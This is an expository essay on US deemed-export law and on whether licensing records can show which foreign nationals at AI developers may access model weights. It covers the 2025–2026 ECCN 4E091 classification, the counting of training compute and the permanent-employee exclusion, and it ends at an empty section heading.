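# Deemed-export licensing records as evidence of foreign-national access to AI technology

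## How export law reaches staff inside American AI companies

When someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign person, US law treats the release as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export. If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa, the law counts that as an export to China, and their employer may need a license first.

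The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, issues deemed-export licenses. Each application concerns particular people and leaves a file. American AI developers hire researchers from all over the world, so these files might show which foreign nationals at a given company the government has cleared to see the company's most valuable technology. Outsiders have trouble learning this any other way.

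### Model weights, and why people ask who can reach them

For an AI developer, the most valuable technology is usually the model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. These parameters make some operations inside a model count more heavily than others, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision about export rules from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Copying the finished weights takes very little computing, and whoever has the copy can run the model, or train it further for another purpose, without repeating the enormous amount of computing needed to train a leading model.

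Developers of closed models keep the weights on machines they control. Customers send requests and get answers, but they never receive the weights, so only a fairly small group of people, most of them staff, can open the weights file.

Legislators and security researchers who want to judge how well a company guards its model weights need to know who has access to them and whether anyone outside the company has checked those people. The company can answer, but outsiders have to take its word. Licensing records look like better evidence because the company doesn't run the licensing process. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) put the maximum criminal penalty for an export violation at $1 million and 20 years in prison, which gives companies a strong reason to apply for a license when the rules require one. The alert also described licensing as the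 way BIS gets the information it needs to assess whether a Chinese national is suitable to receive controlled technology. If that is right, a granted license should mean that someone in government examined the person and agreed to the access.

An outsider may suspect that a developer gives unvetted people access to its model weights, or may want to rebut that rumor. Citizenship matters here because the license requirement depends on it, although it is a poor guide to whether any particular person would steal anything.

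### How an item and a country produce a license requirement

BIS writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to GAO, Congress gave power over these exports to the President, who exercises it mainly through the Commerce Department. Commerce keeps the list of controlled items, requires licenses for them and investigates violations.

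Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations (EAR) cover nearly everything located in the United States, with some exceptions such as published information and the results of fundamental research. But an item subject to the EAR needs a license only if a specific provision requires one, which depends on what the item is and where it is going.

The first comes from the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalog of items that warrant control. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* describes ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each divided into the same five groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3E001, for instance, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology, as opposed to equipment or software. The last three digits fall in a range that BIS uses for national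 security controls. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list get the label EAR99 and usually need no license.

Each entry lists one or more reasons for control, such as national security or anti-terrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column in a second document, the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country. An X where the row and column meet means the exporter needs a license, unless a license exception applies. A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license under stated conditions.

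BIS illustrates the procedure with a hypothetical exporter who wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad. The item falls under an invented entry, 2A000, which BIS controls for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter finds an X in Chad's row under the national security column that the entry names, but none under the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license or an exception. The entry allows one exception for shipments worth up to $5,000, but this shipment is over that limit. It also lists a second exception as available, so the exporter next reads the conditions for that one.

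For some entries, a separate provision states the full license requirement instead of the chart. Controls on the most advanced chips work this way, and BIS changes them often. Its latest revision, effective November 19, 2026, added license requirements for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The license requirement for a given item and country can therefore change from one month to the next.

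A deemed export goes through the same procedure, with the person's country treated as the destination. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, a company must apply for a license when it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States and sending the same technology to that person's home country would require a license, unless a license exception is available. So the employer in the California example has to find the ECCN for the chip design and then check whether exporting it to China requires a license. If the colleague came from a country for which the design needs no license, the employer would not have to apply. The rule would also not apply to a colleague with a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons for this purpose.

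BIS can leave deemed exports out of a license requirement that applies to shipments abroad, which is known as an exclusion. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS had done this with the advanced computing and semiconductor controls it introduced in October 2022. Under those controls, a company needed a license to send the technology to China but not to show it to a Chinese national in the United States. Whether the California engineer's employer needs a license therefore depends on which chip technology is on the screen.

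In its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created a classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the largest closed AI models. It never enforced the classification, and it repealed the rule in November 2026. Gayed (2026) reported the repeal for investors in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*.

### Where the deemed-export rule came from

The rule exists because a person who learns something in the United States can readily carry it abroad, as the Deemed Export Advisory Committee explained in *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007). The Commerce Department had set up the committee, with members from industry, universities and government, to review the rule after a long argument over how far it should extend.

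The committee traced the deemed-export rule to the Export Administration Act of 1979. The Act's definition of an export, as Congress later amended it, was narrower than today's. A transfer to a person inside the United States counted if the person making it knew or intended that the technology would go on to an unauthorized recipient. A transfer to the embassy of a controlled country also counted. An ordinary conversation between two colleagues who don't plan to send the technology anywhere doesn't obviously fit that definition.

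Export officials came to read the law as covering any release of technical data to a foreign national, whatever the parties intended. In March 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, wrote this reading into the regulations. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1994) described the change as codifying a "longstanding interpretation" under which a release of technical data or source code to a foreign national is an export to that person's home country or countries. The rule exempted permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees. It took effect on the day of publication without a prior comment period, partly on the ground that it imposed no new control.

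The rule's critics include the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, whose report noted that the United States was the only member of the multilateral export control regimes with such a licensing system. Other countries relied mostly on visa screening or didn't regulate these transfers at all. The committee used a hypothetical case to show why the rule is hard to get right. A company hires a foreign national with an American doctorate, the best candidate available, to lead research on a commercial material that turns out to have military uses. If license conditions bar the researcher from part of the work, they may be unable to do the job, and both the company and the military lose out. But without those conditions, the researcher could later go home and share all of the work with a foreign manufacturer.

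Given that tradeoff, the committee concluded that the existing system no longer served its purpose. It wanted the government to build "high walls" around a few militarily important technologies and stop placing weaker controls on whole fields. It accepted that some knowledge needs protecting from release inside the country, but objected that the rule covered too much.

Congress kept the deemed-export rule in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which went further than the 1979 Act by writing the rule into the statute itself. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines an export to include "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States, and the definition no longer requires knowledge or intent. The Act also directs the President to protect American technology by prohibiting unauthorized transfers to foreign persons, including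 those inside the country.

Under the Act, showing technology to a foreign colleague is an export, so the deemed-export rule no longer rests on an agency's reading of an older law. The Commerce Department still decides which technology a company needs a license to show, because it chooses what goes on the control list and may create exceptions to the licensing requirements.

In practice the rule has mostly applied to hiring. BIS told the Deemed Export Advisory Committee that most license applications came from companies that wanted to hire a foreign national as a permanent full-time employee. The great majority involved semiconductor, computer or telecommunications technology. Those figures are nearly twenty years old, but the employers and work they describe are roughly similar to AI developers and their work.

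### From license files to a list of people

Suppose, then, that an outsider picks one AI developer and tries to use deemed-export licensing records to work out which foreign nationals there the government has cleared to see the model weights and related technology. The inference needs five premises:

1. The access is a release to a foreign person. What the employee does with the weights or the surrounding technology has to be the kind of act that the regulations count as a release, and the employee has to be someone the regulations count as foreign.
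2. The technology needs a license for that person's country. If it doesn't, the company has no reason to apply, and no file comes into being.
3. The license file contains something definite about that person's access and vetting. It has to show which technology the person may see, and what the government checked before agreeing.
4. The files are complete. Every foreign national whose access needed a license has to appear in them.
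5. An outsider can see the files.

The inference fails if any one of the five premises is false. If the second is false, for example, a developer with no foreign nationals who have access to its weights and a developer with several hundred would both have an empty record, so nobody could use it to tell them apart. If only the fifth is false, the government may hold the list the outsider wants, but that doesn't help the outsider.

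How much each premise matters also depends on what the outsider wants to learn. An outsider who finds a license for a named researcher has learned something about that researcher, even if files on other people are missing. Inferring that a researcher has no access because no license turns up relies much more heavily on the second and fourth premises, since a missing file is evidence only if access would have produced one.

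## When access counts as a release, and to whom

The deemed-export rule applies when someone reveals or transfers technology or source code to a foreign person. An AI developer can usually list the accounts that have permission to open its weights files, but many people with permission never open them, and a colleague without permission can learn in conversation how the company trained the model. So whether the first premise holds depends on the kind of access and on who has it.

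### What counts as a release

As of April 2026, BIS applied the deemed-export rule to releasing or "otherwise transferring" technology or source code that is subject to the EAR. The rule does not cover object code. A release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code to them, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with them orally or in writing.

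Technology is, roughly, the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Buffalo State's *Applicable regulatory agencies*, a university guide to export rules, gives an older wording that covers technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, and technical assistance, such as training and consulting. Source code is a program as programmers write it. Object code is the form a computer executes, which a compiler usually produces from the source code. Someone who has only the object code can run the program but will have trouble working out how it was built.

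BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) defines a release, and under that definition an inspection counts only if it reveals technology. The earlier text had covered visual inspection of American equipment and facilities. BIS dropped that phrase because someone who sees an item briefly doesn't necessarily learn how to make it. A foreign engineer could presumably tour a data center and see the servers that hold the model weights without receiving a release.

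"Otherwise transferring" is broader than "releasing." One commenter found the phrase confusing, but BIS kept it, reasoning that releases are only a subset of transfers. The broader phrase may matter for model weights, because a researcher could copy a weights file to a laptop without ever looking at the numbers. It's debatable whether anyone has revealed anything to that researcher, but they have the file, and "transferring" seems to cover that.

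### Who counts as foreign, and of which country

Under BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, an individual is a foreign person unless they are a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual under immigration law, such as a refugee or someone granted asylum. Foreign companies and governments are also foreign persons. A transfer inside the United States is not an export if neither party is a foreign person.

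Licensing records therefore depend heavily on immigration status. If a Chinese citizen joins an AI developer on a work visa and gets a green card four years later, the developer may need a license to show them controlled technology during those four years but not afterward. The researcher's job, passport and relatives in China may all be the same as before. The developer would never need a license to show the technology in the United States to an Iranian engineer who came there as a refugee. An outsider who finds no license for a Chinese researcher can't tell whether the researcher lacks access or has a green card.

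BIS treats a release to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It wrote this long-standing policy into the regulations in 2016.

The State Department takes a stricter approach in the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), its rules on exports of military items. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a release under the ITAR is an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency. The two rules give different answers for some employees in California:

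| Employee | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa, no other status | China | China |
| Former Chinese citizen who became a Canadian citizen | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of the United Kingdom | United Kingdom | China and United Kingdom |
| British citizen who later also became a Russian citizen | Russia | United Kingdom and Russia |
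| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, not a foreign person | None, not a foreign person |

An outsider who counted licenses for China would miss the Chinese citizen with British residency. This person still holds a Chinese passport, but their employer only has to ask whether the technology needs a license for the United Kingdom. The rule can also work the other way, since the British citizen who later became Russian is treated as Russian.

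It isn't always clear which country is the most recent. Four commenters on the 2016 rule raised problems with deemed exports, particularly the difficulty of determining whether a person has permanent residency in a foreign country. BIS agreed the comments had merit but found the issues too complex to resolve in that rule. The text also doesn't cover a person who acquired two citizenships at birth.

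### Material outside the regulations

Some technology and software is not subject to the EAR, whoever receives it. Unclassified material counts as published, and is generally no longer subject to the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on a public website is enough. A commenter on the 2016 rule called this a loophole, because the site might be obscure and the posting brief, but BIS confirmed that published technology isn't subject to the EAR.

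Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share fall outside the deemed-export rule, so its foreign employees can work with them without a license. This is less certain if the download terms restrict redistribution. Selling access to a closed model doesn't count as publishing its weights, since customers never receive them.

It is harder to say whether leaked weights count as "published". Another commenter pointed out that the definition doesn't seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed but said only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases.

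The other large exclusion is for fundamental research. BIS defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they haven't accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology arising from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. Both companies and universities can use this exclusion, and since 2016 it has mostly not depended on where the research takes place.

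Whether a research result is subject to the EAR depends on whether the researchers are free to publish it. They still count as free to publish if a sponsor reviews a paper solely to make sure it doesn't reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, or delays it briefly to protect a patent. But once a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR.

Whether sharing AI research counts as a release can depend on whether the developer intends to publish it, and that intention can change. Suppose a team at an AI company finds a better way to train models and plans to publish a paper on it. In March, a researcher explains the method to a Chinese colleague on a work visa. In June, the company decides the method is too valuable to publish. The March conversation arguably involved nothing subject to the EAR, but the same conversation in July could be a release.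 Only the company's internal records would show when its plans changed.

The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. If a developer gives its closed weights to a university group that plans to publish its findings, the findings may be exempt, but using the weights for fundamental research doesn't make the weights exempt.

### Whether weights are technology at all

All of this assumes that the deemed-export rule covers model weights. While ECCN 4E091 existed, it settled the question, because the E in the code stands for technology. Now that BIS has removed the classification, the answer depends on the general definitions, which BIS didn't write with neural networks in mind.

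Weights are arguably technology because they are information and nobody can run the model without them. BIS also put them in the technology group when it last classified them. But technology usually means information about how to make or use a product, such as the blueprint for an engine, and the weights look more like the engine itself.

That suggests the weights are software. A computer loads them and uses them to produce the model's output. No programmer wrote the numbers, and nobody can read them the way they would read source code, so if weights are software, they resemble object code. The comparison isn't perfect, because no compiler produced them from source code and they are data that a separate program reads, rather than instructions.

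BIS recently treated model weights as technology, so it seems unlikely to accept an argument that they are neither software nor technology. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and a note BIS added in 2016 confirms that information outside the definition of technology isn't subject to them. If weights are just data, the note would seem to exclude them from the regulations completely.

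Licensing records depend heavily on how model weights are classified. If weights are technology, a foreign researcher who opens the files can receive a release, but it may not require a license, because unlisted technology usually needs none. If weights are object code, a developer can give them to any foreign employee in the United States without making a deemed export. Sending them abroad would still be an export, because that part of the definition covers every kind of item. If weights are neither technology nor software, the regulations don't cover the file even when it leaves the country.

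Treating model weights as technology is probably the safest working assumption, but an outsider shouldn't consider the question settled. People who work on weights also tend to see the source code for training and running the model, which the deemed-export rule plainly covers. Even if weights are object code, an engineer who studies the file may learn how the developer designed the model, and that design information could be technology. So a foreign researcher on the training team has very likely received a release of technology or source code, even if access to the weights themselves doesn't count as one.

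### Querying a model

Most employees of an AI developer only query the model, as its customers do. Long before today's AI models, BIS formed its view of this kind of access in advisory opinions, which it issues to companies that ask how the rules apply to them.

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing isn't subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS has also taken the position that a company can let people abroad use software hosted on an American server without making an export, as long as they can't download the software and don't receive any code, software license key or controlled technology.

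These opinions dealt with remote users, but the reasoning carries over to a foreign employee in California. The employee types a question and gets text back, while the weights stay on the server. Because no one has revealed the weights to the employee, there is no release. Hundreds of a developer's foreign employees could use its best model every day without needing a license for it.

The text a model returns could count as a release even if the user never receives the model's weights. Suppose the developer connects an internal model to its code repository. A foreign employee who can't open the repository asks the model how a training program works, and the answer includes several pages of the company's source code. This may well be a release, because BIS's definition covers written exchanges of source code, and it probably doesn't matter that a model printed the pages.

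In December 2024, BIS added a provision giving software license keys the same classification as the software they unlock. A login for a hosted model looks a little like such a key. This probably changes nothing inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule covers only technology and source code.

The November 2026 rule narrows the advisory opinions for some large users of computing power, without making remote use an export in itself. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from getting around chip controls through data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster explained that a company needs a license to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to customers with headquarters, or an ultimate parent,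 in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries, including China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip capacity, and it can apply to the combined total of several linked data centers.

Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions. The rule also contains statements about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements, and Morrison Foerster called those statements contestable. Wiley concluded that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

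The new requirement changes little for individual employees. It depends on where a corporate customer or its parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese citizen who queries a model for their American employer doesn't trigger it. Licenses under the new provision would concern chips, data centers and the companies that use them, so they wouldn't help an outsider identify cleared staff.

### Opening the files, or only holding the key

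If weights are technology, an employee opening the weights files or copying them to another machine is very likely a release or transfer. If the employee's account has permission to read the files but the employee never uses it, there is no release or transfer. BIS wrote in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal anything. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say this explicitly, but BIS thought the intent was already clear.

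The same goes for an administrator who holds a decryption key but doesn't use it. BIS also provides that the ability to access technology in encrypted form isn't a release if the encryption meets certain standards and the owner hasn't intentionally stored the data in a Country Group D:5 country. An administrator can therefore move encrypted backups between servers without receiving any technology.

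When someone uses a key, BIS treats that person as the cause of the release. Its example is someone who uses a password to take technology from a database, or who hacks into the database. The person who put the technology there isn't normally responsible. The person who uses the password can be liable even without knowing that the technology was controlled.

If a company gives a foreign employee a decryption key with "knowledge" that the result will be an unlicensed release, it needs the same authorization as for the technology itself. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the release will happen, and BIS can infer that awareness from willful avoidance of the facts. An engineer whose job is to inspect the decrypted weights every week will obviously use the key. But an emergency administrator who should need it only if the main system fails might not, and the company could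 reasonably conclude that it needs no license to give them one.

In 2015, BIS proposed a stricter rule that would have defined transferring the means of access to encrypted data as an export in itself. Commenters worried that keys would become controlled items separate from the data they unlock, and BIS adopted the knowledge test instead. Under the proposal, licensing records might have covered more people who only hold keys.

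The State Department also accepts that potential access isn't a release. Steptoe's *Inside DDTC's New Definitions of Export, Re-export, Retransfer*, a law firm's commentary on the department's 2016 rule, described this as a notable change from the department's long-standing view that theoretical access was enough. But the ITAR are still stricter about decryption keys and other access information. According to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Release*, a release includes using access information to enable a foreign person to view unencrypted technical data, and providing access information also requires authorization.

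BIS's approach makes sense for a law about technology transfers, but it leaves out people whom a security team would worry about when assessing how easily an insider could steal the weights. The emergency administrator, for example, could copy everything in one night but might not appear even in a complete and accurate set of deemed-export files.

### Explaining how the model works

A release to a foreign employee doesn't have to involve a computer. If a colleague explains an unpublished training method aloud, and the method is technology subject to the EAR, the conversation is an oral exchange and counts as a release. This is true even if the listener has no permission to open the weights files, and the company's access logs won't record the conversation.

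Knowledge of the training method could matter more than the weights for some kinds of leak, because a person who understands the method may be able to help another company build the next model, not just run an existing one.

The rule fits less well when the foreign employee invents the method. If a Chinese researcher works out a new technique alone, it isn't obvious that anyone has released it to them. If they used the company's controlled technology to do so, that access could have been a release. But a license to receive technology wouldn't necessarily cover a person's most valuable knowledge, which might be something they brought with them or discovered themselves.

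### A colleague in London

Many employees work outside the United States. When a developer sends weights or source code from California to its London office, that is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom. If the London office then reveals technology or source code to a Chinese citizen who works there, BIS calls it a deemed reexport and treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The same basic rule applies to releases in California.

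But BIS excludes many of these releases from the definition of a deemed reexport, provided the London office is authorized to receive the technology or needs no authorization. The company can then share the technology with an employee if it knows that their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency is one to which the technology could go without an individual license. A separate provision covers permanent and regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, which BIS described as close military allies of the United States.

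The Chinese citizen fits neither provision if the technology needs a license for China, but another route is open to permanent and regular employees of other nationalities. The office must have effective procedures against diversion and meet one of several further conditions. For example, the employee could hold a British government security clearance, or the company could screen the employee itself.

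To do that, the company has the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and checks for "substantive contacts" with Country Group D:5 countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, a residence or salary there, and recent or continuing contact with their nationals. Nationality alone doesn't bar someone, but BIS presumes that an employee with substantive contacts poses a risk of diversion unless it determines otherwise. A Chinese citizen who visits their parents in China every year might well fail the test. The company also needs a technology security plan, and it must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer.

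If the employee passes the screening, the London office can share the controlled technology without a further license. This exclusion applies only to releases by organizations outside the United States, so a San Francisco office couldn't rely on the same screening in place of a license for the same person. The London screening may have been careful, but the developer keeps the evidence of it and gives it to BIS only on request.

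## The export classification for frontier model weights, 2025 to 2026

A foreign researcher who receives a release needs a license only if the technology requires one for their country, and most technology doesn't. Model weights were on the Commerce Control List for 22 months, from January 2025 to November 2026, under ECCN 4E091. Although that entry required a license for every country, it would have produced very few files on foreign nationals with access to a leading model's weights, because BIS excluded nearly all the staff of American developers from the requirement. BIS also never enforced the requirement.

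### Why BIS put weights on the list

BIS created the entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule also controlled the advanced chips that developers use for training. According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025), it divided the world into three tiers, with the first getting the most access to chips and the third the least. The first tier was a list of the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. The same list determined how the rule treated weights.

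BIS argued that the weights are the part of a model most worth controlling. A model's architecture and supporting code are often public, or easier to reverse engineer than new weights are to train. Direct access to the weights also makes it easier to remove the safeguards that developers build in against dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. A terrorist organization that obtained the weights once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and further copying would be difficult to stop.

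BIS used the amount of computing used in training as a rough measure of a model's capability, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and similar models were available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

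BIS also wanted people abroad to benefit from American models. The rule focused on the physical location of model weights and large chip clusters, and put no new restrictions on customers who query a model through an app or API.

### Counting to 10^26

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters", meaning all the values learned in training, of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". The total included mathematical operations from pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data) and any later training, such as fine-tuning, but not from collecting and curating the data.

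BIS illustrated how to count training operations with a single-layer model that has N parameters. For each piece of training data, computing an output takes 2N operations, and working backward to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. The same formula gives a reasonable estimate for a large model if all its parameters take part in every step.

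Suppose a developer trains such a model, with 1 trillion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. That takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is just below the threshold. The developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations to train the model to write code. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, so ECCN 4E091 covers the weights.

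Training data generated by another model could also push a model over the threshold. If more than 10 percent of the training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add to its total the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. Suppose the developer in the example skips the coding stage and stops at 9 × 10^25 operations, but 15 percent of those operations used unpublished text from an older closed model that took 4 × 10^25 operations to train. The total is then at least 1.3 × 10^26. Without this provision, a developer could have trained a small model largely on the output of a much bigger one and kept the small model outside the control.

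### Open models and the moving floor

The entry didn't cover published weights. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because these models let small research groups study safety and small companies build specialized products. The government would keep monitoring the risks.

A company can also take an open model, train it further and keep the result closed. ECCN 4E091 didn't cover such a model unless the further training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. (The preamble, BIS's explanation ahead of the binding text, gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) However, the entry has two notes numbered 2. One defines operations as those used in pre-training and all subsequent training, which would make the limit a quarter of the model's total. The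 other concerns the number of operations needed to match the best open model.

Which note applies can change the answer. Suppose the best open model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, and matching it would take the same number. If the limit is a quarter of the total, a company can add up to 4 × 10^25 operations, which brings the total to 1.6 × 10^26. If the limit is a quarter of the number needed to match the open model, the company can add only 3 × 10^25. A company that added 3.5 × 10^25 would be under the first limit but over the second, so it would need to know which note BIS meant.

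The first reading seems more natural, because that note defines the word "operations". But it makes the fixed figure pointless. The entry covered only models at 10^26 or above, and a quarter of any such total is at least 2.5 × 10^25.

A closed model also fell outside ECCN 4E091 if its developer had trained it with fewer operations than someone would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced open model on a range of widely used benchmarks. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert closed weights if better ones were free to download. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so this threshold probably made no difference at first. If a later open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled. BIS meant the threshold only to rise, even if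 training methods improved.

The preamble describes this as an exemption for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the binding text defines it by the number of training operations. A developer with unusually efficient secret methods could therefore have trained a model better than any open one using few enough operations that the entry wouldn't have covered it.

Developers could work out whether a model was below the floor using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a classification. Outsiders would have had trouble doing the same because they would have needed the total number of training operations, including those used to generate any training data, and companies often keep such figures private. Without those figures, outsiders couldn't be sure that a particular model's weights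 needed a license.

### Licenses for weights sent abroad

Section 742.6(a)(13) of the regulations required a license to export covered weights to any country, including close allies. The rule also applied to some foreign-made weights, if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American export law.

One license exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, allowed a developer to send weights to companies headquartered in the 19 listed destinations. The receiving office could be outside those destinations, but not in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. The weights had to go into a facility that met specified security guidelines. An American developer could therefore have stored its weights in its own London data center without an individual license, if the data center met those guidelines.

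The preamble gives two different accounts of how BIS would have judged applications for everyone else. One passage describes a presumption of denial for every application involving covered weights. A later passage limits that presumption to countries outside the list and describes a presumption of approval for the rest. The binding policy, in § 742.6(b)(14), matches neither account. It sets a presumption of denial for end users that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the listed destinations, and no presumption for anyone else. Another part of the rule cites § 742.6(b)(10) for weights, but that paragraph deals with chips.

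The wording fits deemed exports badly because it refers to headquarters, which a person doesn't have. A Chinese intern at an American developer, for example, might need a license to see the weights. If BIS treats the developer as the end user, there is no presumption of denial. If it looks at the intern's country instead, as it does when deciding whether a license is required, it seems likely to refuse. BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to settle this question.

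### The exclusion for permanent employees

Most foreign staff at American developers would not have needed a deemed-export license for model weights. Under § 742.6(a)(13), the license requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports for 'permanent regular employees'" of companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a listed destination. The United States is on the list, so the exemption covered the permanent staff of American AI companies.

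The preamble describes the exclusion as applying to "persons employed by" such companies, which would include interns and anyone else on the payroll. The binding text is narrower, and its definition comes from BIS's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, which a developer's London office could use to share technology with its foreign staff.

Someone can meet that definition in two ways. The first is to be permanently employed, which BIS defines as "for not less than a year". It isn't entirely clear whether a new hire with an open-ended job qualifies on the first day or only after a year. Qualifying on the first day seems the more natural reading, since people would ordinarily call that job permanent from the start.

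The second way is open to contractors. They must have a long-term relationship with the company and work full time for it alone, at its facilities or wherever it sends them. The company must direct their work and set their schedule, and they must sign a nondisclosure certification. If a staffing agency supplied them, it can have no other role in their work and can't have access to controlled technology without authorization.

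BIS once took a stricter view of contractors. Some of its licenses allow only a company's "permanent employees" to access the technology. In 2006, BIS interpreted this condition as excluding contract employees, temporary employees and consultants. Under that interpretation, a developer's long-term contractors would have needed licenses to see the weights. In a separate letter about such a condition, BIS accepted contract employees who worked full time and exclusively for the company, under its direction and with its equipment. The definition BIS wrote into the regulations in 2016 resembles the one in that letter.

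The definition of an employee does not depend on nationality. Other paragraphs of § 734.20 include tests for whether an employee is a national of certain allied countries or has substantive contacts with Country Group D:5 countries, but § 742.6(a)(13) adopted only the definition. It therefore treated a Chinese researcher on the permanent staff of an American developer the same as a Norwegian one.

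These examples assume that the weights are technology, that ECCN 4E091 covers them, and that the person works in California and isn't a permanent resident or refugee:

| Person | Excluded from the § 742.6(a)(13) requirement? |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American developer | Yes |
| Chinese citizen on a two-year contract with that developer who meets all the conditions for contractors | Yes |
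| Chinese citizen on a six-month internship there | No |
| Canadian professor who advises the developer one day a week | No |
| Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a British company's San Francisco office | Yes |
| Norwegian citizen on the permanent staff of an Indian company's San Francisco office | No |

The exclusion depended on the employer and the type of job, but the employer didn't have to be the company that developed the model. If an American developer kept its weights with an American cloud provider, the exclusion would also have covered the provider's permanent foreign staff.

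The wording may have gone further than BIS intended. It covered companies with headquarters in a listed destination "or" an ultimate parent there. An American subsidiary with its own headquarters in San Francisco arguably meets the first condition even if a Chinese group owns it. BIS probably didn't mean to exclude such companies, because elsewhere in the rule it warned cloud providers about foreign companies' American subsidiaries that train covered models, which might pass the resulting weights to their parents.

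The exclusion lifted only the requirement in § 742.6(a)(13). BIS also controlled ECCN 4E091 for anti-terrorism reasons, which required a license for Iran, Syria and North Korea. An Iranian citizen on a work visa would therefore still have needed a license to see the weights, even as a permanent employee.

### What enforcement would have produced

Even if BIS had enforced the rule from the start and every developer had complied, an American developer with 200 permanent foreign employees who could open its weights might have applied for licenses only for two Iranian engineers, several interns and a few outside advisers. It would have had no reason to apply for the Chinese researchers on its permanent staff, the group that American officials tend to worry about most. The licensing records would therefore have omitted most of the foreign nationals with access.

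BIS doesn't seem to have expected a large increase in applications. It estimated that the whole rule, including the chip controls, would add 800 submissions. That estimate doesn't separate weights from chips, or shipments from deemed exports, but it seems too low to cover both worldwide chip licensing and individual licenses for foreign staff across the AI industry.

There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. AI developers hire many of their researchers from abroad, and these researchers may need access to the weights from their first week. Requiring individual licenses could have delayed their work for months and led some of them to join competitors in other countries. BIS had reason to avoid this because it had presented continued American leadership in AI as part of national security. It had also already excluded some advanced chip technology from deemed-export licensing.

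Although the rule was based on the danger of a single stolen copy, it did little to regulate the people best placed to make one. To use the license exception for weights stored in London, a developer would have needed a facility that met BIS's security guidelines. Under § 742.6(a)(13), the developer needed neither a license nor any screening for a permanent foreign employee in San Francisco who could copy the same weights. A developer might have screened its staff anyway, but licensing records wouldn't have shown it.

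### From publication to non-enforcement

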